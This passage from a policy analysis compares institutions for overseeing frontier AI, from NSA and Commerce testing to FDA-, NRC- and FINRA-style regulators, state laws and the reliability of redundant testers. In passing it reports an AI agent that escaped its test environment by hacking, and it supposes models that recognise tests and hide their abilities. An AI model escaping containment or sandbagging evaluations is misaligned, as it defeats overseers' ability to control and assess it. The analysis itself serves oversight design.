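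In late September Trump announced an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI in which the companies promised stronger internal security, independent safety evaluations and oversight by their boards. On 4 October he named Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead the Super Intelligence Force. The other members the Associated Press named were the Pentagon's chief technology officer, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (which enforces competition and consumer protection law) and the head of the federal personnel office, none of whom came from the Commerce Department.

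An intelligence chief, Clayton, runs the task force, but its methods do not come from intelligence work. He used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises the self-regulatory body that brokers fund to police themselves. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the NSA, expected Clayton to let the six companies set up a similar body for AI. The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has until mid-February 2027 to finish. Ashley Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reports that it asked the president's science advisers to study cyber security and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control of models and accountability for them. A few days later, in *The national intelligence chief steering AI*, she described it as focused on using existing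 law to make companies behave responsibly.

Commerce's centre has moved the same way. Its staff now report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). No public report suggests that anyone has built the evaluation centre that security officials proposed in May. The officials got the threshold for cyber abilities, and the president's staff took closer control of the rest.

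### The NSA and Homeland Security, 2009 to 2015

Washington had a similar argument over who should protect civilian networks, and Congress decided against the NSA. In 2009 the Department of Homeland Security was responsible for defending civilian government networks from hackers, but the NSA had most of the skill. That March Rod Beckström, the head of Homeland Security's cyber coordination centre, resigned after about a year. He wrote that his centre had received only five weeks' worth of funding in that time, and that the NSA effectively controlled the department's cyber work through the staff it lent and the technology it supplied. He thought intelligence and network security had different cultures, and that letting one organisation monitor all government networks was dangerous for democracy. A month later the NSA's director, Keith Alexander, said his agency did not want to run cyber security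 for the government.

In 2010 the two sides reached a compromise in which they agreed to exchange staff and the NSA promised technical support. In a trial, the NSA also gave internet providers secret signatures, the patterns that identify known attacks, to help them protect defence contractors. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University found that only two of 52 incidents were detected through NSA data that the companies did not already have, the Washington Post reported in 2012. This was one early trial, but it suggests that secret knowledge is not always far ahead of the industry's.

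Congress argued through 2012 about which agency should lead on cybersecurity. Senators Joe Lieberman and Susan Collins wanted Homeland Security to lead, while John McCain wanted to rely on the NSA and the military, which he thought far more capable. Lieberman and Collins's bill failed twice in the Senate. After Snowden revealed in June 2013 that the NSA had been collecting Americans' phone records in bulk, a plan to send companies' data straight to the agency had little chance. Laws passed in 2014 confirmed Homeland Security's role. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protected companies from lawsuits if they shared data on attacks through the department. It let the president choose a second agency to receive the data, but not the NSA or any other part of the Defense Department. Homeland Security still had to pass the data on quickly to other agencies, including the NSA.

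This let companies deal with a civilian agency that could draw on the NSA's expertise, but it did not make the civilian agency strong. The department's inspector general later found that few companies sent much through the new channel, and CISA, which took over the work in 2018, has now lost a third of its staff. The 2026 order reversed the roles, so that the NSA decides and civilian agencies advise.

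The privacy fear that did most to keep the NSA out of civilian cyber defence is much weaker for AI testing, which is a good reason to treat the two cases differently. Defending networks meant looking at traffic that could include citizens' private messages, whereas testing a model requires only the model.

### Police ministries in Vietnam and China

Vietnam chose the police to oversee network security. Until 2025 its information ministry administered a 2015 law on network information security, while the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, administered a 2018 law on cybersecurity. An attack on a company's servers could easily fall under both. On 1 March 2025 the government merged the information ministry into the science ministry and moved its network security work to the Ministry of Public Security. The stated purpose was a leaner state. To Lam, the Communist Party's general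 secretary, led the campaign and had previously run the Ministry of Public Security for eight years. In December 2025 the National Assembly replaced the two laws with one, which took effect in July 2026.

On paper, this removed in less than a year the kind of overlap that CAC and China's police fought over for several years. It also gave the police a conflict of interest, because they took over MobiFone, one of the country's big mobile operators, in the same reorganisation and now own one of the networks they police. It is too early to say whether Vietnam's networks are safer. The AI law that the National Assembly passed in December 2025 is more relevant to frontier AI, because it gave the science ministry the lead. Even a government whose leader came from the police kept AI under a civilian ministry, probably because it sees AI mainly as a source of growth.

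China's leaders made a comparable choice. The Ministry of Public Security was one of the seven bodies that issued the 2023 rules on generative AI. It helps CAC enforce them, and it applies its graded protection scheme to the servers that models run on. The Ministry of State Security, which handles espionage and counter-espionage, did not sign the rules. It has influence through technical bodies, including a centre that evaluates the security of information technology and runs a national database of software flaws. Both ministries joined the CAC-led team that moved into Didi's offices in 2021.

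The state security ministry's database shows the risk of letting an agency that hacks also publish software flaws. The security company Recorded Future found in 2017 that the database was usually quick to publish flaws but slow with some that Chinese state-linked hackers were using. The next year the company found that the database's managers had changed the publication dates of at least 267 entries, hiding the delays. Since 2021 companies in China have also had to report flaws in their products to MIIT within 48 hours. In 2023 Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso of the Atlantic Council traced how those reports reach the state security ministry. If a Chinese model found flaws as fast as Mythos does, the ministry's hackers might learn of them before the public had a patch.

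### An examiner that also attacks

The NSA has a similar conflict. General Joshua Rudd heads both the agency and Cyber Command, the military's hacking force, and has set up a joint task force to put companies' models on top-secret networks, according to The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks*. Defense One cites reports that the agency is using Mythos to test American military defences and to see how well the model finds weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. In June, about six Anthropic engineers were working at the agency to help it use Mythos. Nobody had confirmed whether this included attacks, according to Small Wars Journal's *NSA Embeds Anthropic Engineers for AI Cyber Ops* (2026), which summarises the Financial Times.

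The conflict matters in two ways. First, a tester that finds a new software flaw through a model should tell the software's maker, but an attacker would rather keep it secret. In 2017, criminals and then states launched attacks that spread around the world using a tool stolen from the NSA, which exploited a Windows flaw the agency had kept secret for years. Second, covered models go to the government early, so an agency that wants "all the models" has a reason to set a low threshold for coverage. Developers might then face reviews that have little to do with danger. No public evidence shows that the NSA has done this, but none is likely to emerge because the benchmark is classified.

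The NSA's defenders have a decent answer to concerns about software flaws. American agencies have a formal process for deciding whether to disclose the flaws they find, and in 2020 the NSA publicly reported a serious one in Windows to Microsoft. Defenders can also argue that an agency without offensive experience would be bad at judging hacking ability, so any competent evaluator would have some conflict of interest. Letting the NSA run the tests while another body decides which models are covered would partly address that conflict.

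### Narrow tests and secret results

The NSA's mandate covers only cyber abilities. Its staff have no special knowledge of pathogens, and the June order does not call for tests of whether a model evades its operators. This may be less of a problem for loss of control, because the OpenAI agent that escaped its test environment in the summer did so by hacking. The NSA knows how intruders escape from sealed systems and would have something to teach the people who build them. It would be less help in working out why a model tried to escape, which takes the kind of research the companies and Britain's institute do.

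Secrecy has a more certain drawback. In *CAISI Letter* (Budd, 2026), Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, praised the NSA's cyber expertise but asked the White House to let Commerce's centre keep working and, where possible, publishing. He pointed out that businesses had learned of security flaws in DeepSeek's Chinese models from the centre's reports, and that outside researchers build on published results. Secret findings can protect the government's own networks, but a hospital can't use them when choosing software. The Federation of American Scientists similarly notes that the government helps to choose trusted partners without published criteria, and it wants NIST to publish some in consultation with the NSA and CISA.

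Security services can publish when their governments want them to. Britain put its National Cyber Security Centre inside GCHQ in 2016, and the centre routinely issues public warnings and advice to companies. Nguyen suggests a looser arrangement for AI. Security officials would tell an outside laboratory, such as the nuclear weapons laboratory Sandia, what they most need measured, and the laboratory would work with the industry's own body. That would protect the secrets and leave the testing with people who can talk to the companies, but it would again separate the people who have the knowledge from those who make the decisions.

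### Whether companies and allies would cooperate

Commerce officials warned in May that companies would stop volunteering their models if intelligence agencies did the testing, and that other countries would see the tests as a weapon. The first warning looks overstated so far. The Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk because the company refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. While Anthropic and the Pentagon were in court, the NSA got exemptions and kept working with the company. Developers have commercial reasons to cooperate with a customer that large.

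However, the dispute may have made companies more careful about what they agree to. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) reports that the memorandum of 5 June lets the government end contracts with suppliers whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with its policy. If the same department handles testing and contracts, a company might reasonably wonder whether a bad test result would be kept separate from a contract dispute. Hadas Gold also reports that some in the administration thought the NSA's rules on sensitive information would complicate testing. A developer cannot fix a flaw if its engineers lack the clearance to hear about it.

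Other governments are a harder problem. Britain and the other close intelligence partners of the United States already exchange secrets with the NSA, so they could probably accept its findings. Germany may be more wary, because it learned in 2013 that the agency had apparently targeted Chancellor Angela Merkel's phone. European regulators who have to justify a decision in court also cannot cite a classified benchmark they have never seen. The Chinese government would have no reason to believe the NSA's findings, which would be a problem in talks where each side wants the other to take its warnings seriously.

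## The case for a new, separate body

Commerce promotes American business, the NSA breaks into foreign networks and CAC polices what people may read, and each brings that older job to frontier AI. A body created only for AI safety would have no older job to protect. By July 2026 the heads of three leading laboratories wanted something like this, and Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) sorted their plans by the institution each had in mind. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft and can ground them. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wants a self-regulatory body, which an industry funds to police its own members under a government agency's supervision. Sam Altman of OpenAI wants a US-led forum modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency that certifies countries as well as companies. A single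 government could set up either of the first two, which differ mainly on whether the state itself decides if a model may go on sale.

### One goal and its own payroll

One argument for a single-purpose body is that the results of safety work are hard to measure. In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that when someone has several tasks and the boss can measure only some of them, strong rewards for those tasks draw effort away from the rest. A commerce minister can point to exports and investment every quarter, but nobody can count the attacks that a careful test prevented. Officials responsible for both trade and safety testing will tend to neglect the testing, even if they take it seriously, a problem that a body with only one task avoids.

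A new law can also lift the federal pay rules that make it hard for Commerce to recruit AI experts. Congress already lets the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises financial markets, pay more than ordinary departments, and a private body can set its own salaries. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis expects the industry to provide most of the funding, because the body would need world-class researchers and enough computing power to test models on a large scale.

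A separate body is also harder to weaken quietly. If Commerce's testing centre had had its own statute and budget, officials would have needed a vote in Congress, or at least a public explanation, for some of the changes they made to it in 2026.

### A regulator that can refuse

American drug law shows why the power to refuse approval matters. A company must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it tests a new drug on people, and the agency has 30 days to stop the trial. Before it can sell the drug, the company must prove that it is safe and works, and the agency's reviewers check the data themselves. In 1960 one reviewer, Frances Kelsey, began asking for better evidence that thalidomide was safe from the firm that wanted to sell it in the United States. By the time the firm gave up in 1962, doctors in Europe had linked the drug to severe birth defects in thousands of children.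 Kelsey could keep asking because the firm could not sell the drug until she was satisfied. Commerce's AI testers can also ask for more evidence, but the developer can release its model while they wait.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) goes further by monitoring reactors after licensing them and keeping inspectors at each plant. In 1987 it shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania because operators had been sleeping in the control room, and the plant stayed closed for about two years. The NRC is also the only one of the three agencies outside a government department. It was created by breaking up a body that both regulated and promoted nuclear power. The FDA belongs to the health department and the FAA to the transport department. All three agencies can refuse approval, but a government could also give that power to a new regulator inside Commerce, as the three frontier AI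 bills that Hashim and colleagues compared would do.

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* sets out the most detailed version of this design by a company head. A qualified outside tester would check any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power for four risks: cyber attacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. If the results were bad enough, the government could block or reverse the release. The testers could be government employees or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. Amodei wants the law to limit the blocking power to those four risks and to guard against political favouritism. This is understandable, since the Pentagon had already declared his company a supply-chain risk.

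OpenAI also proposed outside evaluation that June, but the evaluator it described would not be able to stop a release. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed the proposal and found that most of what it needs to work does not exist yet and that policymakers would have to build much of it.

The comparison with drugs and reactors has weak points. A drug trial counts outcomes in patients, and there is no equally settled way to measure whether a model would help a terrorist. The drug system is also slow. Amodei estimates that a drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through it, and wants to shorten that, while an AI model may be out of date in one. In 1992 Congress tried to speed up the FDA's part by letting the agency charge companies fees to hire more reviewers, in exchange for deadlines. Reviews became much faster, but in 2008 the political scientist Daniel Carpenter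 and two colleagues reported that drugs approved just before a deadline had more safety problems afterwards than other drugs. FDA staff disputed the data, but the finding suggests that testing a frontier model in 30 days could miss safety problems.

Release may also be too late for a regulator to step in. The NRC gets involved before a company builds a reactor. A rule that starts at release would let a developer use a dangerous model internally for months, and the OpenAI agent that escaped in the summer of 2026 did so during a test.

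A regulator with one goal can also become too cautious, because the public blames it for accidents but rarely for useful products that never appear. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) approved no new reactor construction between 1978 and 2012. Cost and weak demand explain much of that, but Congress thought the regulator was partly responsible, and in 2024 told it to rewrite its mission statement so that licensing would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear power.

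The Trump administration briefly considered the drug model. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, floated it after Anthropic announced Mythos, and CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* records pushback from the industry and other parts of the White House. The June order then ruled out mandatory licensing. Congress revived the idea in September. *Thune sees role for Congress on AI* (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026) reports that Senate Majority Leader John Thune, a Republican, said guardrails for frontier models made sense to him. He was working with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar on a bill that would put developers under federal oversight. Senator Bernie Sanders went further, wanting a pause until the country had a new cabinet agency for AI. On 14 September Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". By December Congress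 had passed none of these proposals.

### A FINRA for AI

Hassabis's plan, published on 14 July, borrows from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit organisation that regulates more than 3,000 American brokerage firms. FINRA writes rules, licenses brokers, watches trading for manipulation and punishes offenders. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) notes that members' fees fund it. According to FINRA (2026), it keeps fines separate from its operating budget and restricts how it can spend them, so it gains less from fining people.

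FINRA's power comes from the government. Federal law requires almost every securities firm that deals with the public to join, and the SEC approves FINRA's rules, inspects its work and hears appeals against its penalties. Public governors must outnumber industry governors on FINRA's board.

The AI version would start by writing benchmarks. A model that scored above the thresholds would count as "frontier-class", wherever its developer was based and whether or not the developer published its weights (the learned numbers that let others run it). Developers would voluntarily submit such models up to 30 days before release. The body would test them for dangerous cyber and biological abilities and for signs of deception, working with federal agencies and the national laboratories on national security matters. It would replace its benchmarks perhaps every three months. At first the AI laboratories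 would help write them, but later the body would write its own and keep them secret so that nobody could train a model to pass. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. If the danger became serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the AI laboratories.

Hassabis told Axios in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) that he wanted a board with an independent majority, including winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. He hoped the body could be running before the end of the year. Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised the plan. Jack Clark of Anthropic called it "excellent", though Anthropic wanted the government to have the final word.

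Speed is the best reason to prefer this design to a statutory regulator. A private body can hire people and rewrite a test without going through federal rulemaking, which commonly takes more than a year. The voluntary stage also needs no new law. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) makes the argument from the right, but acknowledges that the newspaper had published a case for abolishing FINRA as an unaccountable private government a year earlier.

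### Five open questions

Vinh Nguyen, a former NSA official, wrote *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* for the Council on Foreign Relations with Elham Tabassi, who used to advise NIST on AI, and Kat Duffy. They accept the institutional form as reasonable but list five questions that Hassabis left open: independence, national security, legitimacy, access and talent, and measurement.

The paper compares companies that pay their own evaluators with the bond issuers who paid credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. The public majority on FINRA's board is meant to prevent such conflicts of interest, but the paper cautions that public members may develop their own over time.

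FINRA's history supports the worry. Its predecessor ran the Nasdaq stock market and policed the dealers who traded there. In 1996 the SEC found that the organisation had failed to act while dealers kept the gap between buying and selling prices artificially wide, which cost investors money. It had to give the public at least half the seats on its board and spend an extra $100 million on enforcement. In November 2026 Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* reported that FINRA had asked the SEC to approve a board with an industry majority. Lawyers who represent investors had already told a House hearing that FINRA was appeasing the firms it regulates, according to PIABA's *FINRA’s Rulebook Revamp Takes a Beating at House Hearing*.

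An AI body would probably be easier for industry to capture than FINRA. Thousands of firms fund FINRA, so it can act against any one of them without risking much of its budget. Perhaps six companies would provide most of the AI body's funding, and losing one could cut its budget by a sixth. Those companies also have the lawyers and staff to get through a complicated certification process, which most start-ups and open-source developers lack. A strict test could therefore protect the public and also shield the biggest companies from competition, and it would be hard to tell which purpose had shaped it.

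The body would raise a national security question that has no parallel in finance. It would hold unreleased models from every leading laboratory, which would make it a prime target for foreign spies, and some of its findings would have to be kept secret. Close supervision by the intelligence agencies might turn it into an extension of them, without the legal controls that they work under, but if they were not involved, dangerous model abilities might go unexamined.

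Allied governments may not accept an American organisation funded by American companies as a legitimate judge of international standards. The authors also expect the public to distrust a tester that ignores jobs, privacy and inequality, but adding those subjects would take away the single purpose that is the body's main attraction.

Companies now give testers access to their models one release at a time, under confidentiality agreements, and can stop giving it. An independent board would not change this if participation remained voluntary. In addition, most of the people who can test frontier models properly work for the companies that build them.

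The last question is measurement. Models quickly outgrow benchmarks, testers often do not report how uncertain their results are, and a developer may change a system the week after it is certified. The frequent updates and secret tests Hassabis proposes would help with outgrown benchmarks but not much with changes made after certification.

Nguyen and his co-authors would separate three jobs from the start. Funders outside the industry would pay for defining "safe", companies could pay for the shared testing tools, and evaluation would have its own finances. This is the best answer to the capture problem so far, but someone would still have to find the outside funding.

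In November 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a brokerage firm before the SEC reviewed the decision, because a private body may not exercise that much government power alone. A private AI body that blocked a model would face the same challenge, so a government official would probably have to confirm each refusal. If competitors agreed to a slowdown, they could also break antitrust law unless Congress or a supervising agency had authorised it.

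### From a draft order to a task force

Three days after Hassabis published his essay, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped write a similar plan and that Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing it. According to the report, carried in Claims Journal as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), the new body would answer to the SEC. Wall Street, which feared AI-driven hacking, and Silicon Valley would both have a say in the standards. Officials had not decided who would pay for the body or what tests it would run.

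They then drafted an executive order. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported that the draft had circulated inside the administration before work on it stopped. By mid-September, the plan was apparently for a Treasury official to be the supervisor instead of the SEC, and Trump was telling the public that he was a sufficient guardrail himself.

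Parts of the plan survived in the companies' September accord with Trump and in the Super Intelligence Force's demand for outside auditors. But the task force is temporary, and the companies will hire their own auditors. With less than a month left in the year, the standards body Hassabis had hoped to see running did not exist.

Gadinis (2026), a law professor at Berkeley, doubts in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* that Washington should create a new federal AI regulator. He argues that any such regulator would answer to the White House, since the Supreme Court ruled in June that the president can dismiss the heads of nearly all agencies. He prefers the model of international accounting standards. Professional accounting bodies started writing these in 1973, and for years the profession controlled the process. In 2001, under pressure from the SEC, the standard-setters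 became full-time, gave up their ties to accounting firms and took salaries from a foundation they did not control. Since 2009 a board of public regulators has been able to veto appointments to the standards board, but not its other decisions. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the standards. An AI version would set requirements for laboratories, and auditors would check compliance. However, the accounting standard-setters took 28 years to become independent of the profession, and an auditor cannot stop a release.

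### What state legislatures have created

State legislatures have faced the same choice of institution, and the results suggest how far elected politicians will go.

California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024, came closest to creating a separate body. Early versions put a Frontier Model Division inside the state's technology department. Legislators dropped the division that August but kept a nine-member Board of Frontier Models inside the Government Operations Agency, which would have approved rules on which models the law covered and how auditors should check them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, mainly because it regulated models by their size and cost, which he said could give the public a false sense of security about smaller ones.

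SB 53, which he signed a year later, does not create a board. The largest developers must publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the response to wildfires and earthquakes. They must also send the office summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from models they use internally, which plans built around release tend to miss. The office collects these documents and will publish anonymised summaries, but the law does not require it to test models or judge whether a company's framework is adequate. The attorney general enforces the law.

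New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, created an office for frontier AI inside the state's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers and has had cybersecurity rules for them since 2017. The office can write rules and will assess large developers and report on them every year.

| | California, SB 1047 | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
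| New body | Board of Frontier Models | None | Office inside the financial regulator |
| Time to report an incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Largest fine | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, 30% for repeat offences | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat offences |
| Power to approve releases | No | No | No |
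| Outcome | Vetoed in September 2024 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 |

Even the most ambitious of these bills did not let officials approve or block a model before release. When states created a new body, they put it inside an agency that already had staff and a budget. This evidence is only moderately useful for predicting what Congress will do, since states cannot run classified tests and have reason to fear that Washington will override them. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June that the House draft by Obernolte and Trahan would override state laws for three years. The FRONTIER Act, which they introduced in July with other sponsors, would set uniform national rules on audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for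 advanced AI* (2026). If it passed, New York's office might have little left to do.

### Time, staff and older agencies

How long a new body would take to build depends on whether it starts from nothing. Critics say it would take years, while the models it should test will arrive within months. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, and the bureau opened a year later because it took over powers and staff from existing regulators. An AI body could likewise absorb Commerce's testing centre, but the centre is small, and moving its staff would interrupt their current testing. Passing the law could also take longer than building the agency.

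The shortage of testers is harder to solve. A separate body would compete with the NSA, the Energy Department and the companies for the same few hundred people, and each agency would still want some experts of its own. Higher pay would help it recruit them, and Hassabis's industry funding makes higher pay possible, but that funding also makes capture likely. Mandatory fees set by law, like the FDA's, would reduce that risk, although the FDA still has to negotiate its fees with the drug industry every five years.

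The other obstacle is that creating a regulator does not take powers away from older agencies. Even if an American AI regulator had cleared Fable 5 in June 2026, the Commerce Department could still have used export law against the model without consulting the regulator. Congress could fix this by requiring other agencies to consult the regulator before they restrict a model. Those agencies would surely oppose this requirement, and Congress would have to write it into the original law, before the regulator had any allies.

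In *Financial Crises Teach Us*, Graham Steele (2026) raises a broader objection to the industry-funded version. He argues from the history of financial regulation that self-regulatory bodies can do a narrow job but cannot replace public oversight. Supporters of Hassabis's plan can accept that, since FINRA has always worked under the SEC. But AI has no equivalent of the SEC yet, and a Treasury official with no testers of his own would be a weak substitute.

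### Starting as a nameplate

A new body can become stronger than its founding document provides for. CAC began in 2011 as little more than a second name for the State Council Information Office. Over the next decade, China's leaders added to its powers and staff, which was easier because the office already existed.

This is an argument for New York's approach. A small office inside a financial regulator can register the companies, learn what their reports mean and wait for an incident that makes legislators willing to give it more power. By the same reasoning, advocates of a national body should probably care less about its initial rank than about whether it can take in staff and powers later. Hassabis's plan partly follows this design, with a voluntary first stage and a mandatory second one.

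An American body would have no patron like Xi. Trump's term ends in January 2029, and he has shown little interest in a regulator that could overrule him. Without a patron, a new body can exist in name only, as CAC did for three years.

CAC's origins in a propaganda office also weaken the claim that a new body starts without an older mission. Bank supervisors will shape how New York's AI office works. They are used to demanding documents and inspecting companies, which should help, but they have never had to determine whether a model is hiding its capabilities.

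## The case for several agencies, and what overlap does

Even with a new regulator, older agencies would keep their existing powers over AI, so some overlap would remain. Supporters of a shared mandate want to use that overlap by having more than one agency examine the same model. Each agency would remain responsible for the risks it knows best, and a coordinator would stop them from working against each other.

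### What sharing offers

A single model might help one user alter a virus, help another break into a power company, and mislead the people who run the model. Asia Society describes AI as a technology that cuts across the domains into which the state divides its work. Washington's specialists in weapons, hacking and disease already work in different agencies, so a single regulator would have to hire them away or train its own. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), an official body that advises agencies on procedure, considers access to specialised expertise a key advantage of shared mandates, but warns that agencies can waste it by working at cross-purposes.

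Competing agencies can also check each other. An agency working alone may adopt the outlook of the companies it meets every week, or stop questioning its own methods. Government Executive's *When Interagency Conflict Is a Good Thing* (2018) summarises work by the law professors Daniel Farber and Anne Joseph O'Connell, who think some conflicts between agencies prevent groupthink and make decisions more legitimate to the people affected.

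Sharing oversight also protects against the collapse of any one agency. The turmoil at Commerce's testing centre in 2026 did not affect the Energy Department's nuclear tests, which were a separate programme. This protection is limited in the United States because the president can now dismiss the heads of nearly all agencies, which makes the agencies less independent of each other than they look.

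### Rules with many signatures

China uses a version of this model. Seven agencies issued the 2023 rules on generative AI: CAC, the planning agency NDRC, the broadcasting regulator, and the ministries of education, science, industry and public security. The rules require each authority to supervise generative AI within its existing remit, much as the 2000 regulation did for websites. But this time CAC runs the filing system, so a company does not need seven approvals, though it still needs any licence that another law requires for its line of business.

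When agencies sign a rule jointly, they have their arguments before it comes out. Each signatory also shares the blame for the rule, which makes it harder to disown. In 2009 the Finance Ministry could distance itself from the Green Dam filter because MIIT had sent out the order alone. However, every signatory can ask for changes, and outsiders rarely learn what the agencies gave up to reach agreement.

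CAC, the NDRC and MIIT issued the rules on AI agents in May 2026. Trivium China's *CAC, NDRC, and MIIT lay the groundwork for agent regulation* (2026) calls them high-level opinions that follow a familiar pattern of speeding up development while tightening security. Two of the three agencies are mainly responsible for growth, which may help explain why the rules give developers duties but don't require them to pass a test. The police signed the 2023 rules but not these, although they would probably have to investigate if an agent broke into someone's servers.

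The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which appeared in February 2025 on the sidelines of the Paris AI summit, is also a shared body. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), which draws on dozens of interviews, describes it as a coalition of universities, government-backed laboratories and two research bodies under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Its phone number and address are at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Canada, France and India also built their AI safety institutes out of existing organisations. CnAISDA mainly represents China abroad and advises the government, and its exact relationship to the state is unclear.

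With the network, the government did not have to choose among institutions that all wanted the role, and members kept their own work. CAICT, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence have run evaluations that range from checking for content the government dislikes to testing whether a model can advise on making dangerous chemicals. Singer and colleagues say the quality of this work is sometimes unclear. They were also surprised to find among the members the China Center for Information Industry Development, an MIIT body with little connection to AI, and suggest that it may be there to represent industry.

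China has several testers, but nobody has to compare their results, and the association cannot tell any of them to test a particular model. This also makes talks with Washington harder, because a US agency has to deal with a Chinese network. Asia Society thinks the planned dialogue between the two governments could force China to concentrate its testing in a smaller group with real powers, and would welcome that. It also describes the wider Chinese system as fragmented by design, because Xi has balanced senior leaders' portfolios instead of putting AI under one chain of command. Agencies that check each other are useful to a leader who worries about any of them becoming too strong, whether or not they make models safer.

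### Why duplication can be worth paying for

The political scientist Martin Landau opened a 1969 article on duplication in government by describing an emergency landing he had been through as a passenger. Something had gone wrong with the rudder, and the pilot compensated with other features of the aircraft. Landau concluded that an airliner is reliable because it is "very redundant", meaning it has more parts than it strictly needs. Government reformers, by contrast, usually treated duplication as waste.

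He drew theoretical support from the mathematician John von Neumann, who had shown that a system can be more reliable than any of its parts. Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022) reproduces the central claim, that it takes "only arithmetic increases in redundancy to yield geometric increases in reliability". If a part fails one time in ten, two independent copies fail together one time in 100, and three one time in 1,000. Each added copy costs about the same and divides the risk by ten.

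Parts that depend on each other have the opposite effect. A process with 100 steps that each work 99 per cent of the time succeeds only about 37 per cent of the time, because any failed step ruins it. Overseeing a frontier model also takes a series of steps. If setting the threshold, testing, reporting, deciding and enforcing each go right nine times in ten, the whole process works 59 per cent of the time. A second tester who raised the testing step to 99 per cent would lift the total to only 65 per cent, because the other four steps could still fail. With Fable 5, the failure seems to have come at the deciding step, after the testing.

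A second agency can also reveal mistakes that the first doesn't know it is making. According to Acquisition Talk, the Pentagon paid more than $400 million per rocket launch on average, and learned how inflated that price was only after SpaceX built a rocket that could do the job for under $100 million. Landau, quoted in Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021), made the same point about organisations, arguing that nobody could detect an error in one with the minimum number of parts.

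Landau and Chisholm (1988), in *The arrogance of optimism*, wanted managers to search for the failures that could destroy a programme and add spare capacity there, rather than duplicate everything. Boeing did this by fitting three inertial navigation systems in the 747. They thought independent experts should do the searching, since people rarely look hard for flaws in their own plans. To show the danger of lean organisations, they used the example of Chrysler, which stopped keeping stocks of parts to save money. Soon afterwards, a strike idled 21,000 workers at plants that were not on strike, because those plants had run out of parts.

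### Two testers, worked through

Suppose two agencies each test every frontier model before release, and each misses 30 per cent of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the safe ones. Their combined error rates depend on how they work and on what happens when they disagree.

| Arrangement | Dangerous models missed | Safe models held up |
|---|---|---|
| One tester | 30% | 10% |
| Two independent testers, either can block | 9% | 19% |
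| Two testers using the same test | 30% | 10% |
| Two independent testers who relax and each miss half | 25% | 19%, if false alarms stay the same |
| Two independent testers who must agree to block | 51% | 1% |

If two testers each miss a dangerous model 30 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, both will miss it 9 per cent of the time (0.3 × 0.3). If they run the same test, the second tester learns nothing new, and both will miss it 30 per cent of the time.

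Real testers would fall somewhere in between. Suppose 20 per cent of dangerous models can recognise a test and hide their abilities from anyone, and that each agency misses one in eight of the rest. Each agency alone would miss 30 per cent of dangerous models, two together would miss 21 per cent, and a third would lower that only to about 20 per cent. Engineers call such a shared weakness a common-mode failure, and in nuclear plants and aircraft it comes mostly from errors in design and maintenance. Two AI testers could develop a shared weakness by hiring from the same laboratories, using the same published benchmark, or accepting the same restricted version of a model from its developer. A government that pays for a second tester should therefore insist on different methods and full access for both, even if this looks wasteful.

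Testers may also relax when their work overlaps. In *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, Ting (2003) objected that earlier work had treated agencies like machine parts with fixed failure rates, although agencies respond to each other. In his model, a political leader chooses how many agencies should do a job, and each agency then chooses its policy or how much effort to make. Duplication can help the leader when the agencies' aims differ from hers. It helps less if even one agency has aims close to hers, and several agencies may then do worse than one, probably because of a collective action problem in which the others can leave the work to the most committed agency. He also found that duplication can be unnecessary if the leader can take the job away from an agency that performs badly.

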